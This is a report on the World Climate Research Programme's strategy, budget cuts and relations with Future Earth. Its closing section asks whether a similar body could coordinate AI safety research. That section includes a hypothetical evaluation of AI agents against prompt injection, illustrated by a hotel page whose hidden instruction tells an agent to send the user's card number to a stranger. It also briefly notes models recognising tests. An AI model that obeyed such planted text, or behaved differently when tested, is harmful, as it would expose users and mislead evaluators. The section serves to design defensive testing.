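The committee did not close any of the Lighthouse Activities or core projects. It asked its task team on science strategy to consider whether to do so, and the team is due to report at the 2027 session. The committee has found it easier to end smaller efforts, such as a temporary team on early-career researchers, which it disbanded in 2025. At that same 2025 session, it reversed an earlier decision to withdraw from *10 New Insights in Climate Science*, an annual publication, and agreed to work on it with Future Earth again.

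### The white paper on 2029–2039

Stan and Naish wrote their white paper to start discussion of the next strategy. They propose eight priorities: interactions within the Earth system, the water cycle, machine learning, ice loss, sea-level rise, extreme events, the carbon cycle, and regional information about risk. They also want to give equal weight to physical science, data science and benefits to society, whereas the WCRP has mainly tried to understand how the climate works.

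Machine-learning models trained on past weather may fail in a climate two to four degrees warmer, so Stan and Naish recommend common standards for testing them, patterned on CMIP. The research priorities include carbon dioxide removal but not solar radiation modification.

The white paper is much less specific about what to stop. It calls for identifying work with lower impact and priority but names none, and it describes all research under the current plans as relevant. The eight priorities are also broad enough to include almost every existing group.

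When the committee discussed the paper in April 2026, people mostly asked for additions. Some thought it neglected atmospheric science or the living world, and the International Science Council said climate communication was missing. Others warned against moving too far from fundamental research. These responses were natural because Stan and Naish had presented the paper as a starting point, but they did not shorten the list.

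### Useful continuity or an inability to stop

So many groups may have survived because scientists want to protect the contacts they provide. The core projects keep specialists in touch for decades, long after individual experiments end. CLIVAR took over the questions that TOGA and WOCE left open, and CliC has continued much of the work on ice-sheet and glacier models organised under the Grand Challenges. A new group might take years to rebuild such connections.

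A less flattering explanation is that the WCRP cannot stop anything important because it does not pay for the research. An agency that ends a grant can spend the money on something else, but the committee would free up little money by closing a core project. This makes it easier to create a group than to close one, even when the old group is no longer useful.

The case for continuity is stronger for the core projects than for the Lighthouse Activities. Even the core projects' critics on the 2018 panel thought they were performing well, whereas the WCRP created the Lighthouse Activities on the understanding that they would end. But most Lighthouse Activities are still well within their ten years, so it is too early to say that the time limits have failed. The committee also lacked the evidence to choose between them, because it did not order a systematic comparison of all its activities until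 April 2026. Without such a comparison, an activity is most likely to close when its own leaders offer to stop, as the leaders of Safe Landing Climates did.

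## Paying for coordination without money for research

When the committee considered which activities to close, it had only a small sum to divide. The money was for meetings, travel and staff, because national agencies pay for the research itself.

### The Joint Climate Research Fund

The sponsors' contributions go into the Joint Climate Research Fund, an account that WMO holds. Every two years, the committee prepares a budget with the secretariat's help, and the governing bodies of all three sponsors must approve it. Under their 1993 agreement, the sponsors normally pay equal amounts. If they approve different levels, the lowest one applies.

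If two sponsors are willing to pay 500,000 Swiss francs each and the third only 300,000, each share falls to 300,000, so a shortfall of 200,000 from one sponsor reduces the total by 600,000. The rule means that no sponsor has to cover for the others, but it multiplies any cut. The agreement therefore lets a sponsor pay more without matching funds.

This exception became the norm. The sponsors paid equal shares in the early years, but ICSU and the IOC could not match WMO's rising contributions. Slingo and colleagues found that by 2017 WMO was providing more than 80 per cent of the fund, including about 1.5 million francs a year for staff. WMO receives its money from governments, whereas the IOC depends mainly on UNESCO's budget and ICSU on its members' subscriptions. ICSU no longer paid into the fund directly, but it gave help in kind and encouraged national contributions.

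The fund can also accept money from other contributors whose purposes fit the sponsors' aims. The World Climate Research Programme's *WCRP Sponsors* lists eleven countries that have contributed, mostly through academies and research councils such as Britain's Royal Society. The US Global Change Research Program, which coordinates climate research across federal agencies, provided the American grant, and the National Science Foundation administered it.

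Host countries and agencies pay for the international project offices separately. This gives the WCRP staff it could not otherwise afford, but Tim Naish, the committee's chair, warned in May 2025 that an office can lose its funding at short notice. The joint fund could not easily replace that money. A typical core project was due to receive 40,000 francs from the fund in 2026, which would probably not pay one experienced scientist for a year in Europe or North America.

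### The budget for 2026

In May 2025 the secretariat presented two forecasts of the following year's income. These figures, in Swiss francs, come from the World Climate Research Programme's *Financial Landscape And Opportunities*, a set of slides for the committee:

| Source | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| WMO | 320,000 | 208,000 |
| IOC | 23,000 | 23,000 |
| United States | 457,000 | 0 |
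| Other countries | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Total | 950,000 | 381,000 |

The budget has no line for permanent staff, presumably because WMO pays them separately. WMO therefore remained the largest supporter overall, but the United States was expected to provide almost half the money for activities. The US grant accounted for about four-fifths of the difference between the two cases.

The WCRP's groups had asked for about 1.24 million francs. The secretariat did not expect to know what would happen to the American and WMO money until September or October, so the finance committee planned for the worst case. It set aside 74,000 francs for running costs, which left 307,000 for activities. It then added 163,000 from the reserve, for a total of 470,000, or about 38 per cent of the requests.

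WMO was also expected to give 20,000 francs for one modelling group. With this included, the initial allocations were:

| Recipient | Requested | Allocated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six core projects | 645,000 | 275,000 | 43% |
| Six Lighthouse Activities | 350,500 | 100,000 | 29% |
| WCRP Academy | 135,000 | 70,000 | 52% |
| Programme-wide work | 110,000 | 45,000 | 41% |

Most activities lost about two-thirds of their funding. The finance committee started from 40,000 francs for each core project and 15,000 for each Lighthouse Activity, then made small adjustments. The atmosphere project, for example, got an extra 5,000 for its general assembly. Travel money was for essential meetings only, such as a new group's first in-person meeting or a large conference held every four years. The committee also protected some training for young researchers and the assessments intended for the IPCC.

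The Academy's relatively high share is misleading, because 55,000 of its 70,000 francs was for its support office. Naish warned that the WCRP could not keep paying for this office unless its finances improved.

To save money, the Joint Scientific Committee moved its 2026 session online. Meeting online is a drawback for a body whose main work is bringing people together. At that session, the leaders of the ocean project reported that virtual meetings were less effective, and those of the water and energy project also listed the limitations of such meetings as a problem.

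The reserve was available partly because the WCRP's groups had already cut their spending in 2025. The secretariat expected to end that year with about 700,000 francs, compared with 511,000 without the cuts.

### The lost grant and the outlook for 2027

By April 2026 the secretariat could confirm that the American grant was gone and that WMO had reduced its contribution. The committee left the 2026 budget unchanged because it had planned for both.

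The sponsors could not make up the loss. In May 2025, according to WCRP, UNESCO was cutting its budget by 30 per cent as a precaution while a major donor country reviewed its support for United Nations agencies. WMO had also made precautionary cuts, and it later reduced its funding for staff by 7.2 per cent. Health Policy Watch reports that voluntary contributions helped close WMO's budget gap for 2026, but its secretary-general considered 2027 more uncertain.

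The International Science Council (ISC) warned more broadly in November 2025 that cuts to research posed "existential risks" for long-standing scientific networks. University World News' *Global call to protect climate science and collaboration* (2025) quotes the statement. The ISC sponsors such networks and so has an interest in the matter, but the WCRP's accounts support the warning.

The secretariat told the April session that the reserve could cover less of the gap in 2027 than in 2026. Some participants also objected that the committee's own budget seemed too large compared with those of the core projects. Before the committee's closed meeting, the reserve turned out to be about 260,000 francs larger than the secretariat's cautious estimate, and New Zealand offered additional money. According to WCRP, the committee then approved a revised 2027 budget that increased funding for the core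 activities.

This gives the programme time but does not solve the problem, because the extra reserve is worth little more than half of one year's American grant and the WCRP can spend it only once. The World Climate Research Programme's *47th Session of the WCRP Joint Scientific Committee (JSC-46) Annotated Agenda* (2026) warned that the 2027 session, which would normally be in person, might have to be at least partly online again.

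### Whether a small budget steers billions

Supporters of the WCRP argue that its small budget has a very large effect. Slingo (2019), in *Review of the World Climate Research Programme*, wrote that the programme provided "massive gearing" from national research funding, and that the IPCC's sixth assessment would draw on more than $4 billion of nationally funded research. The 2018 review had put national investment in CMIP6 alone at over $3 billion, including supercomputers and scientists' time designing experiments and developing and running the models.

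If the WCRP cost about 3 million dollars a year, as in the mid-2000s, it would have cost 24 million over the eight years from the start of planning for CMIP6 to the IPCC's report. Dividing the larger figure for research by this total gives about 170 dollars of research for each dollar spent on coordination.

But this ratio does not measure the effect of coordination. National agencies would have paid for much of the research anyway, because they want climate models for their own forecasts and policies. The ratio also leaves out the project offices and the volunteers' unpaid time, which coordination requires. If the sponsors had halved the WCRP's budget and national spending had stayed the same, the ratio would have doubled, even if the coordination had become much worse.

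A better measure would compare the research that took place with what the same money would have produced without the WCRP. Nobody can observe this directly, but even a small improvement could cover the cost of coordination. If coordination made 4 billion dollars of research 1 per cent more useful, the gain would be worth 40 million dollars, more than the 24 million it cost. A gain of this size is plausible for CMIP, since common inputs and file formats save many groups from repeating the same work. It would mean that the WCRP helped agencies get more from their money, which is a more modest claim than saying it directed their spending.

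There is also some evidence that the WCRP steered national research. Slingo and colleagues reported that funding agencies used its advice when they set national priorities. But the same agencies had stopped taking part in its strategic discussions, including the National Science Foundation, which had once attended the committee's sessions frequently. Witnesses said that funders had left partly because they saw no strong link between the committee's decisions and what the core projects did. Their withdrawal suggests that they probably did not rely heavily on the committee's priorities.

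### From the International Group of Funding Agencies to the Belmont Forum

Research funders have also formed their own international groups. The International Group of Funding Agencies for Global Change Research (IGFA) gave national agencies a place to compare their plans. The sponsors' first review, in 2009, recommended that the WCRP work through IGFA to find money beyond its usual sources. That year some of the largest agencies began meeting as the Belmont Forum, which eventually took over IGFA's role.

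The Belmont Forum's members fund research together through joint calls for proposals. They agree on a theme, and each interested agency decides how much to offer. Suppose Brazilian, German and Japanese scientists apply as a team. A joint panel judges the proposal, and if it succeeds, each country's agency normally pays its own scientists. Agencies find this easier to accept than a common fund because their money goes to scientists in their own country. But scientists whose national agency has not joined a call usually have to find their own money to take part.

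By 2017 the Belmont Forum had 26 member agencies on six continents and had funded 48 projects. One of its calls for proposals, on climate predictability and the links between regions, was very close to the WCRP's research. Slingo and colleagues were concerned that the WCRP did not seem to be using such opportunities. But the forum concentrates on research that combines disciplines and involves the people who will use the results. It leaves fundamental science, which is most of what the WCRP coordinates, to the national agencies.

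The WCRP appears to have little influence over the Belmont Forum. The 2018 panel wanted the WCRP to appoint a representative who could deal with the forum at a high level, and to approach the forum in partnership with Future Earth. By May 2025 the forum was one of Future Earth's sponsors, and the WCRP was an observer on Future Earth's governing council. This gives the WCRP a useful contact but no vote on the themes of the forum's calls.

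The panel also suggested that the WCRP promote a separate alliance of funders for fundamental climate science and the next generation of models. Such an alliance would suit the programme better because it could support work that the Belmont Forum does not. The fundraising plans of 2025 and 2026 focused instead on individual governments, foundations and companies.

### Turning to foundations and companies

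In May 2025 the committee decided to set up a fundraising group. The WCRP was already approaching the European Commission, research institutes, private foundations and governments that did not contribute. Daniel Kull, who directed WMO's development partnerships, told the committee that climate funds could provide moderate sums for research but had complex procedures. He said that development banks offered small, narrowly targeted amounts, and that large foundations could give substantial support, but only after trust had been built.

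WMO was managing 59 projects worth about 135 million francs, with money from climate funds and foundations. The WCRP cannot simply apply for similar grants to pay for its meetings, because donors usually want a defined project. Its regional information project, RIfS, got around this by arranging a contract to bring together research on climate change in Africa, with money administered by Canada's International Development Research Centre. Such a contract can pay for staff and useful work, but it does not replace money that the committee can spend on whatever it considers most important.

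Kevin Bourne, head of markets at the company Vyzrd, argued for approaching the finance sector. Investors already use climate projections to estimate risks and set prices, so they benefit from research they have not paid for. He supported Naish's idea of asking "clubs" of companies to contribute together. A club could reduce the influence of any single donor, though its members might still share an interest in particular results, such as estimates of local flood risk.

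Fundraising progressed slowly. In April 2026, almost a year after deciding to set up the fundraising group, the committee was still asking its leaders to form it. The committee had begun discussions with the Wellcome Trust, a British health research foundation, and planned a fundraising meeting in Geneva for June. The secretariat was also developing a Climate Champions scheme to recognise major donors. By September, the World Climate Research Programme's *WCRP Partnerships and Sponsorships* was inviting companies, governments and foundations to get in touch. However, the new income that the committee named when it revised its 2027 budget came from the New Zealand government.

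### Safeguards against undue influence

Private money could distort the programme's priorities even if no donor interfered with the results. A bank or insurer has good reason to pay for regional projections and much less reason to pay for research on the deep ocean. If companies funded only regional projections, the programme might shift towards their needs without the committee deciding that it should.

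The main safeguard is WMO's check on a donor's reputation. The committee also plans new guidance that would require company scientists who join its steering groups to be active in research and declare any conflict of interest. In April 2026, participants suggested that the WCRP publish a list of approved donors and direct private money to specific activities, such as conferences. Sponsoring a conference gives a company publicity without making a permanent office depend on its money.

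A donor could pass a check on its reputation and still change the research agenda through its funding. For example, a respected company might want to fund only the work that helps its business. The procedure does not require the committee to assess this effect.

The simpler procedure that the secretariat agreed to explore would apply at least to smaller donations and would save volunteers' time. But even a small donation can matter to a project. In 2026, a company's donation of 40,000 francs to a typical core project would have matched what the project received from the joint fund.

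## Sister programmes and their merger into Future Earth

For much of its history, the WCRP shared its field and some of its funders with three sister programmes that studied other aspects of global environmental change. Those three programmes no longer exist, and most of their projects moved to a new organisation, Future Earth, which the WCRP decided not to join. The three programmes announced Future Earth in 2012, and it had a working secretariat by 2015.

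### Chemistry, life and society

The WCRP began with the physics of climate, but physics alone cannot show how much carbon dioxide will stay in the air. Plants and the sea absorb part of it, and people decide how much to emit. Leemans and Fortuin, in *Emergence of transdisciplinarity in global environmental change research*, give the dates of the programmes that covered these subjects:

- **International Geosphere-Biosphere Programme (IGBP), 1987–2016:** ICSU sponsored this programme on how living things and chemical processes interact with the physical climate. One early project measured the flow of carbon between air and sea. The two ocean stations it started in 1988, near Bermuda and Hawaii, still take measurements.
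- **DIVERSITAS, 1991–2015:** UNESCO and ICSU were among the sponsors of this programme on biodiversity. Its scientists were heavily involved in the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment of 2005, which helped to establish the idea of ecosystem services, the benefits that people get from nature.
- **International Human Dimensions Programme (IHDP), 1990–2014:** ICSU, its social science counterpart and the United Nations University sponsored this programme on how people cause environmental change and respond to it. Its best-known work concerned institutions, such as laws and treaties. One of its projects, Earth System Governance, continues as a research network with its own journal.

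The IGBP was the sister programme closest to the WCRP. Warming changes how much carbon the land and sea absorb, so climate modellers needed the IGBP's specialists when they began adding the carbon cycle to their models. Slingo and colleagues found that the two programmes had worked closely together, though with some tension. In 2007 the two programmes helped to run a workshop in Sydney to record the gaps in knowledge that IPCC authors had noticed, according to *Relations with Non-Governmental Organizations* (2008), a set of reports to SCOR, an international committee on ocean research.

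### The Earth System Science Partnership

In 2001 the four programmes formed the Earth System Science Partnership to study the planet as a single system. It had joint projects on carbon, food, water and human health.

The Global Carbon Project shows why a partnership made sense. It draws up an annual budget for carbon dioxide, in which emissions from fuel and land clearing should equal the amount that builds up in the air plus what the ocean and land absorb. Estimating every term takes specialists in energy statistics, ocean chemistry and plant growth, and no single programme had them all.

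ICSU and the funding agencies' group, IGFA, reviewed the partnership in 2007. The panel thought the subject deserved a strong partnership. But according to SCOR, it found that the partnership had too few staff and too little money to take a leading role, and that too many people had never heard of it or considered it marginal. ICSU's 2009 review of the WCRP found that the partnership's role was still not clearly distinct from those of its parent programmes, at a time when competition for funds was tight. The reviewers wanted the programmes to develop a framework for joint research, starting with a 12-month study organised by the sponsors.

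The partnership's design probably caused much of this weakness. Each of the four programmes kept its own committee, staff and projects, so the partnership was an extra layer that depended on them for people and money. The programmes also shared some funders. CCSP, then the American government's climate research programme, reported supporting the partner programmes.

The WCRP's leaders were open to joint work. Its director in 2008, Ghassem Asrar, and its committee chair that year, Antonio Busalacchi, helped Leemans and colleagues write the partnership's strategy, *Developing a common strategy for integrative global environmental change research and outreach*. Leemans and Fortuin later argued that teams from several disciplines were slow to produce results but that other scientists cited their papers more often. Leemans had a stake in the partnership's reputation, but the carbon project supports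 the argument, since it has outlived the partnership and now also produces budgets for methane and nitrous oxide.

### Who pushed for a merger

The pressure for a single programme came at least partly from the research's sponsors and funders. In 2010 ICSU published a list of "Grand Challenges" for sustainability research, unrelated to the WCRP's later themes of the same name. The funding agencies in the Belmont Forum issued a similar "Belmont Challenge". *Global Change Science*, a blog post about the initiative, traces Future Earth to these two documents. It lists the WCRP among the programmes involved, so some observers evidently expected the WCRP to take part.

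The programmes announced the merger in 2012 at the Planet Under Pressure conference, and Future Earth formally launched at the United Nations' Rio+20 summit that June. Its planners published an initial design in late 2013. The Earth System Science Partnership closed that year, and the three sister programmes followed between 2014 and 2016.

Many of the sister programmes' projects kept their names and scientists when they moved into Future Earth, including the Global Carbon Project, IGAC on atmospheric chemistry, and AIMES on modelling the whole Earth system. The coastal project, LOICZ, became Future Earth Coasts. Other projects had finished, or nearly finished, before the merger. In its report for 2008, IHDP said that its project on institutions had published its main findings, and that two more, on human security and on industry, had begun to summarise theirs. The merger therefore abolished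 the programmes but kept many of their research communities together.

### What "co-design" meant in practice

Future Earth was meant to help solve environmental problems as well as study them. Its planners wanted the people who would use the research to help design it, and Leemans and Fortuin describe three steps:

1. Users, such as a ministry or a farmers' association, describe a problem, and researchers work out which parts of it they can investigate.
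2. Researchers choose the methods and discuss their findings with the users as they go, so that either side can correct a badly framed question.
3. Researchers publish the results, and users encourage their own organisations to act on them. This usually raises new questions, and the process begins again.

Users improved the science in ATEAM, an older European project. Its researchers expected farmers to abandon land around the Mediterranean, and assumed that natural vegetation would return and store carbon. Local participants feared that scrub would spread and catch fire. The researchers added fire risk to their models, and such fires have since occurred. But the project did not pay the participants to take the results back to their organisations, and Leemans and Fortuin think the project probably had little effect on society.

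A three-year research project on climate adaptation in Central America included workshops with the people who ran village water systems in a dry region, but water management did not improve. The workshops were a poorly funded addition to the research and were held too rarely to build trust.

Most of Future Earth's co-designed projects were still under way when Leemans and Fortuin wrote, so there was little evidence on whether co-design led to better decisions. They complained that too many projects still consulted users only at the end. Specialists had also concluded that a single discipline could best handle some simple problems. Co-design has an obvious limit for the WCRP because, although a town can help to frame a study of its reservoir, few users could say how oceanographers should measure heat two kilometres down.

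### A secretariat in nine places

Unlike the WCRP, Future Earth divided its secretariat among several countries. By 2026 it had hubs in Africa, Canada, China, France, Japan, South Asia, Sweden, Taipei and the United States. Each hub can raise money locally and work with nearby researchers. Quebec's research fund, for example, has supported the Montreal hub since 2015, according to Sustainability in the Digital Age, which hosts the hub. Some hubs also have a global task. The Swedish hub runs the secretariat of the Earth Commission, a group of scientists who estimate safe limits for the planet.

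The disadvantage is that the coordinators themselves need coordinating. In November 2024 Future Earth and Arizona State University announced a central hub for this purpose, according to ASU News' *ASU to host new Global Coordination Hub* (2024). By the time the hub launched in May 2026, the plan had changed. idw's *Future Earth launches Global Coordination Hub* (2026) reports that the university would share the hub with a climate service centre in Germany, where the executive director would work. That summer Future Earth was still looking for a director, who would have a central role in fundraising. The director of the Swedish hub was coordinating the secretariat in the meantime.

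Future Earth also gives its members a formal say in how it is run. Its General Assembly, established in 2021, meets once a year and elects the council that sets priorities, according to the University of Hamburg's *Prof. Dr. Jana Sillmann appointed as Co-Chair of the General Assembly* (2026). The WCRP's sponsors, by contrast, choose its committee.

### Why the WCRP stayed out

Slingo and colleagues give three reasons for the decision. Climate scientists valued their growing links with weather research and other parts of WMO. Some feared that the WCRP would get lost in Future Earth's very broad agenda. They were also concerned that pressure for practical applications would weaken fundamental research.

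The possible loss of WMO money and staff posts in a merger led by ICSU may also have been a consideration. The IGBP had less to lose because it had no comparable link to the weather services.

Senior figures at ICSU and Future Earth told the 2018 review panel that they regretted the decision. They thought it had wasted an opportunity to bring the communities together and had led to duplication and competition for money. Future Earth's ocean network, for instance, could not achieve much without CLIVAR, the WCRP's ocean project. CLIVAR took part, but the two organisations had to spend extra time and money arranging this.

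The panel wrote that by staying separate the WCRP had "lost the ability to lead or co-lead", but it also concluded that joining Future Earth "would not have been a good outcome", because links with weather research and climate services were becoming more important. The lost leadership was in global environmental change research as a whole, including biodiversity and society. The WCRP still led physical climate science, and a co-chair of the IPCC's Working Group I told the panel that no other body could coordinate basic climate research internationally.

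The WCRP also probably would not have led Future Earth if it had joined. The IGBP, the most similar programme, gave up its name and committee. Joining might have improved the WCRP's access to the Belmont Forum, but little of the forum's funding is suited to the WCRP's fundamental research.

The separation did the most damage where the programmes' subjects overlap. Warming affects the carbon cycle partly by changing rainfall, so researchers have to study the physical climate and the carbon cycle together. But after the merger, the WCRP coordinated one part of Earth system modelling while Future Earth's AIMES project coordinated another, and the panel heard that this had fragmented the modelling community. In atmospheric chemistry, the WCRP's SPARC project, Future Earth's IGAC and a WMO monitoring programme tended to involve the same scientists. SPARC and IGAC set up a joint comparison of chemistry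 and climate models, which shows that projects from the two programmes can cooperate if their members want to.

### The two organisations in 2026

The two organisations differ in size and structure:

| | WCRP | Future Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | WMO, IOC and ISC | ISC, UNESCO and the Belmont Forum |
| Staff | One secretariat, plus offices for individual projects | Nine hubs and a new coordination hub |
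| Main groups | Six core projects and six Lighthouse Activities | 25 research networks |
| Scientists | Perhaps 12,000 in 2017 | More than 30,000 |
| Money | 470,000 francs for activities in 2026, besides staff | Divided among hubs and their backers |

The WCRP figure for scientists is a rough estimate. Slingo and colleagues reported about 3,000 in SPARC and similar numbers in the other three core projects, and some people must have belonged to more than one. The Future Earth figure comes from Blake (2026), *Future Earth Releases 10 Year Impact Report*. The two organisations may define participation differently, so the table does not prove that Future Earth is more than twice as large.

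Output is even harder to compare. Blake credits Future Earth's community with 6,700 publications in ten years, fewer than one for every four of its scientists, so the count must omit most of what they published. Counting papers would also undervalue the WCRP, because its most widely used product is CMIP. Future Earth has no equivalent, and its most prominent results are syntheses, such as the Earth Commission's study of "safe and just" limits for the planet, published in *Nature*.

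The organisations have opposite financial weaknesses. The WCRP has a clear centre but depended heavily on one American grant. Future Earth could probably survive the loss of one hub more easily, but a local funder has less reason to pay for work that benefits the whole network. Future Earth had to create a coordination hub after ten years, which suggests that this work had been neglected.

By 2026 the WCRP had also moved closer to Future Earth's way of working, notably through My Climate Risk and the white paper on its next strategy. The programme still faced pressure to be useful, but because it was independent, its committee could decide how fast to respond.

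Relations between the WCRP and Future Earth were cordial but fairly loose. At the committee's session in May 2025, the WCRP chair, Tim Naish, suggested re-engaging formally. AIMES was already working with the WCRP on several projects, and Future Earth presented a new comparison of how models behave when parts of the climate system cross tipping points.

The most visible joint product of Future Earth and the World Climate Research Programme is *10 New Insights in Climate Science*, an annual review for policymakers that they produce with the Earth League, an alliance of scientists. It consists of a peer-reviewed article and a shorter policy report. *10 New Insights in Climate Science 2025/2026*, published in October 2025, covers research published between January 2024 and June 2025. The review gives governments a more recent summary of the research in the years between IPCC reports.

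In May 2025 the committee agreed that the WCRP would take part in the review again, but promised only that WCRP experts would help write the 2026 edition. Anything more would depend on how much time the secretariat had. The committee allowed the WCRP's logo on the 2025 report once its chair and the head of the secretariat had checked it.

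## Whether a similar body could steer AI safety research

AI safety research aims to make AI systems trustworthy rather than more capable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) divides it into four areas: assessing risks, building reliable systems, controlling systems in use, and helping society withstand misuse and failures. Companies, universities, non-profit groups and government institutes do this research, and no single body directs it.

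### The bodies that already exist

Five international efforts already assess AI safety research, set priorities for it, test models or fund projects.

The International AI Safety Report, which governments requested at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, resembles the work of the IPCC. According to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a representative to its advisory panel, but the experts who wrote it had full discretion over the content. The second edition, published on 3 February 2026, reviews evidence without making specific policy recommendations (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*).

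The UN General Assembly established a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve until February 2029 and must report every year, according to Minkara of the UN's Washington information centre. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against (Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026)). The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans its first comprehensive one for 2027, according to the UN (2026). Like the Safety Report, the panel assesses evidence and does not fund research.

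The Singapore Consensus sets research priorities. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the July 2026 edition, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. Singapore organised the meeting that May where they discussed it. A Singaporean government agency ran the secretariat with Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute, two organisations concerned with AI risk.

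Government institutes in nine countries and the European Union work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) notes that the network's founding statement set no specific goals and said only that cooperation "may include" coordinating research. Members pay for their own institutes. Canada, for example, is investing 50 million dollars in measures that include expanding its institute, according to ISED's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*. In July 2026 the network completed its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

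The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) leads, is the only one of the five set up to fund research. Governments, companies and charities contributed £27 million to its first round, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. More than 800 applicants from 42 countries competed for 60 grants of £50,000 to £1 million. When the institute announced the grants in February 2026, it said applications for another round would open that summer, but it later said on its page for *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

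### Why proposals usually copy the IPCC or CERN

People who propose a new international body for AI have usually modeled it on institutions other than the WCRP. Maas and Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals in *International AI Institutions* (2023). The usual model was the IPCC for building scientific consensus and CERN for joint research. Many other proposals called for an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Maas and Villalobos mention the WMO, which hosts the WCRP, only as a promising example that the literature had not explored. Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research*, also finds that CERN and the IPCC have received substantial attention.

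The IPCC and CERN are the more popular models for AI because the IPCC publishes famous reports and CERN has a famous laboratory, while most of the WCRP's results appear under the names of other institutions. But these two models leave a gap. AI already has two bodies that assess research, as the IPCC does for climate. A "CERN for AI", which the scientist Gary Marcus suggested in 2017, is still an ambiguous idea. According to GCSP, a Geneva policy centre, it could mean training the most advanced models, building socially useful applications or doing basic research on safety. Some versions would need very expensive computers.

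The WCRP coordinates laboratories that keep their own models, staff and money. AI companies are unlikely to give up any of these, so the arrangement suits them better than a shared laboratory would. The WCRP was eight years old when governments created the IPCC, but in AI, governments set up the assessments while joint experiments were still small and few.

### What would correspond to the WCRP's tools

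**Common experiments with an open archive.** The network has run three joint tests of AI models. In the most recent, institutes tested agents, AI systems that can plan and carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser. The tests covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan led the work, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

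The experiments are therefore possible, but an archive as open as CMIP's would damage some of them. Climate modellers can publish an experiment and reuse it for years. If evaluators publish their test questions for AI models, the questions may end up in the training data of later models, which can then score well without being more capable. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by Canada's AI safety institute, concludes that evaluators can greatly reduce this contamination only by withholding a large proportion of the questions. Some AI models, unlike climate models, also show signs of recognising a test, so their behaviour in it may be a poor guide to their behaviour in ordinary use.

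The institutes have made the most progress on shared measurement. The network's guide separates how evaluators obtain a model's answers from how they score them. Scoring should always be the same for every model, but the instructions given to them may differ if the aim is to find the best that each can do, because wording that suits one model can make another look weaker than it is.

However, the guide covers only tests that a computer can score. It leaves out agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a dangerous task. These are some of the most important measurements for safety, and the institutes have yet to agree on guidance for them. The network plans to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

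**Time-limited projects.** TOGA needed ten years to cover more than one El Niño. Few questions in AI safety require such a long wait. One of the Singapore priorities is to make safeguards survive in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Casper and Mindermann think carefully filtering the training data is the hardest safeguard to remove after release. Several laboratories could train small models with and without the filtered material, then measure how much retraining it takes to restore the missing knowledge. Such a project might take a year and would have a clear end. The Alignment Project's grants are also temporary, but they support 60 separate projects in fields from mathematics to economics and were not designed to answer one question.

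A volunteer steering committee of 14 reviews the Singapore Consensus's list of priorities. Its members come from North American, Chinese and Singaporean institutions and from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The WCRP's committee has more influence because it approves the leaders and plans of permanent groups, while the Singapore committee has no such groups to supervise. The Singapore committee could gain similar influence if joint experiments carried its name and needed its approval. Members with ties to the companies being tested would have to declare those ties and stay out of some decisions.

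The WCRP's budget for activities in 2026 was a small fraction of what the Alignment Project awarded in one round. A pooled fund the size of that budget could pay for a few coordinators, a secure archive and travel for members with less money. At present the Singapore meeting depends heavily on its host, and the network depends heavily on its members' own budgets. Pooling would spread the cost, although the WCRP's loss of its American grant shows that it helps little if one contributor supplies half the money.

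### An illustration: a shared test of AI agents

The following test is hypothetical and its numbers are invented. It concerns prompt injection, in which somebody hides an instruction in a web page or document so that an AI agent obeys it instead of the user. For example, a user asks an agent to book a hotel, and the hotel's page contains a hidden instruction to send the user's card number to a stranger. The agent passes if it books the room and ignores the hidden instruction.

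Four developers and three government institutes take part. The institutes write 600 tasks of similar difficulty, publish 200 and keep 400 secret. Each developer runs the public tasks on its own model. The institutes run the secret tasks on each model through a connection the developer provides, and the developer agrees to delete its record of them.

Every model does all the tasks twice. In the common setup, all the models have the same tools and instructions. In the developer's setup, each has the filters and other protections that its customers would get. Suppose that one model passes these shares of the tasks:

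| | Public tasks (200) | Secret tasks (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Common setup | 90% | 78% |
| Developer's setup | 97% | 95% |

The evaluators first need to know whether the gaps between public and secret tasks could be due to chance. If the tasks are independent and equally difficult, chance alone should produce a gap larger than m only about one time in 20:

m = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

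- p₁ and p₂ are the shares of public and secret tasks that the model passed.
- n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of public and secret tasks.

For the common setup, m is about 6 percentage points and the gap is 12, so the model has probably trained on the public tasks or very similar ones. For the developer's setup, m is about 3 points and the gap is 2, which could easily be chance.

The model passes 78 per cent of the secret tasks in the common setup and 95 per cent with the developer's filters, so some of the protection comes from the filters. A business that built its own product on the model without those filters would be much less safe than the developer's customers. Evaluators could not tell this from one overall score.

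The test requires 4,800 runs. At £5 each, they would cost £24,000 in computing, and each developer would pay £6,000 to run its own model. The institutes would pay the staff who write the tasks and check the automatic scoring. A pooled fund of perhaps £250,000 would cover a coordinator, two meetings and the archive.

The participants would share the results at three levels, broadly following the Canadian institute's advice:

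- **Everyone** would see the method, the 200 public tasks, the versions of the models, all the scores with their uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest.
- **The institutes and the developer concerned** would see the attacks that succeeded, so that the developer could fix the weakness before others exploited it.
- **The institutes alone** would keep the secret tasks, and would replace some of them before each new round.

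Computing is the cheapest part of this test, although tests in which agents work for days would cost far more. The difficult part is getting all four developers to promise beforehand to publish whatever the test finds, because a developer that did badly would want to withdraw before publication.

### The case for a coordinating body

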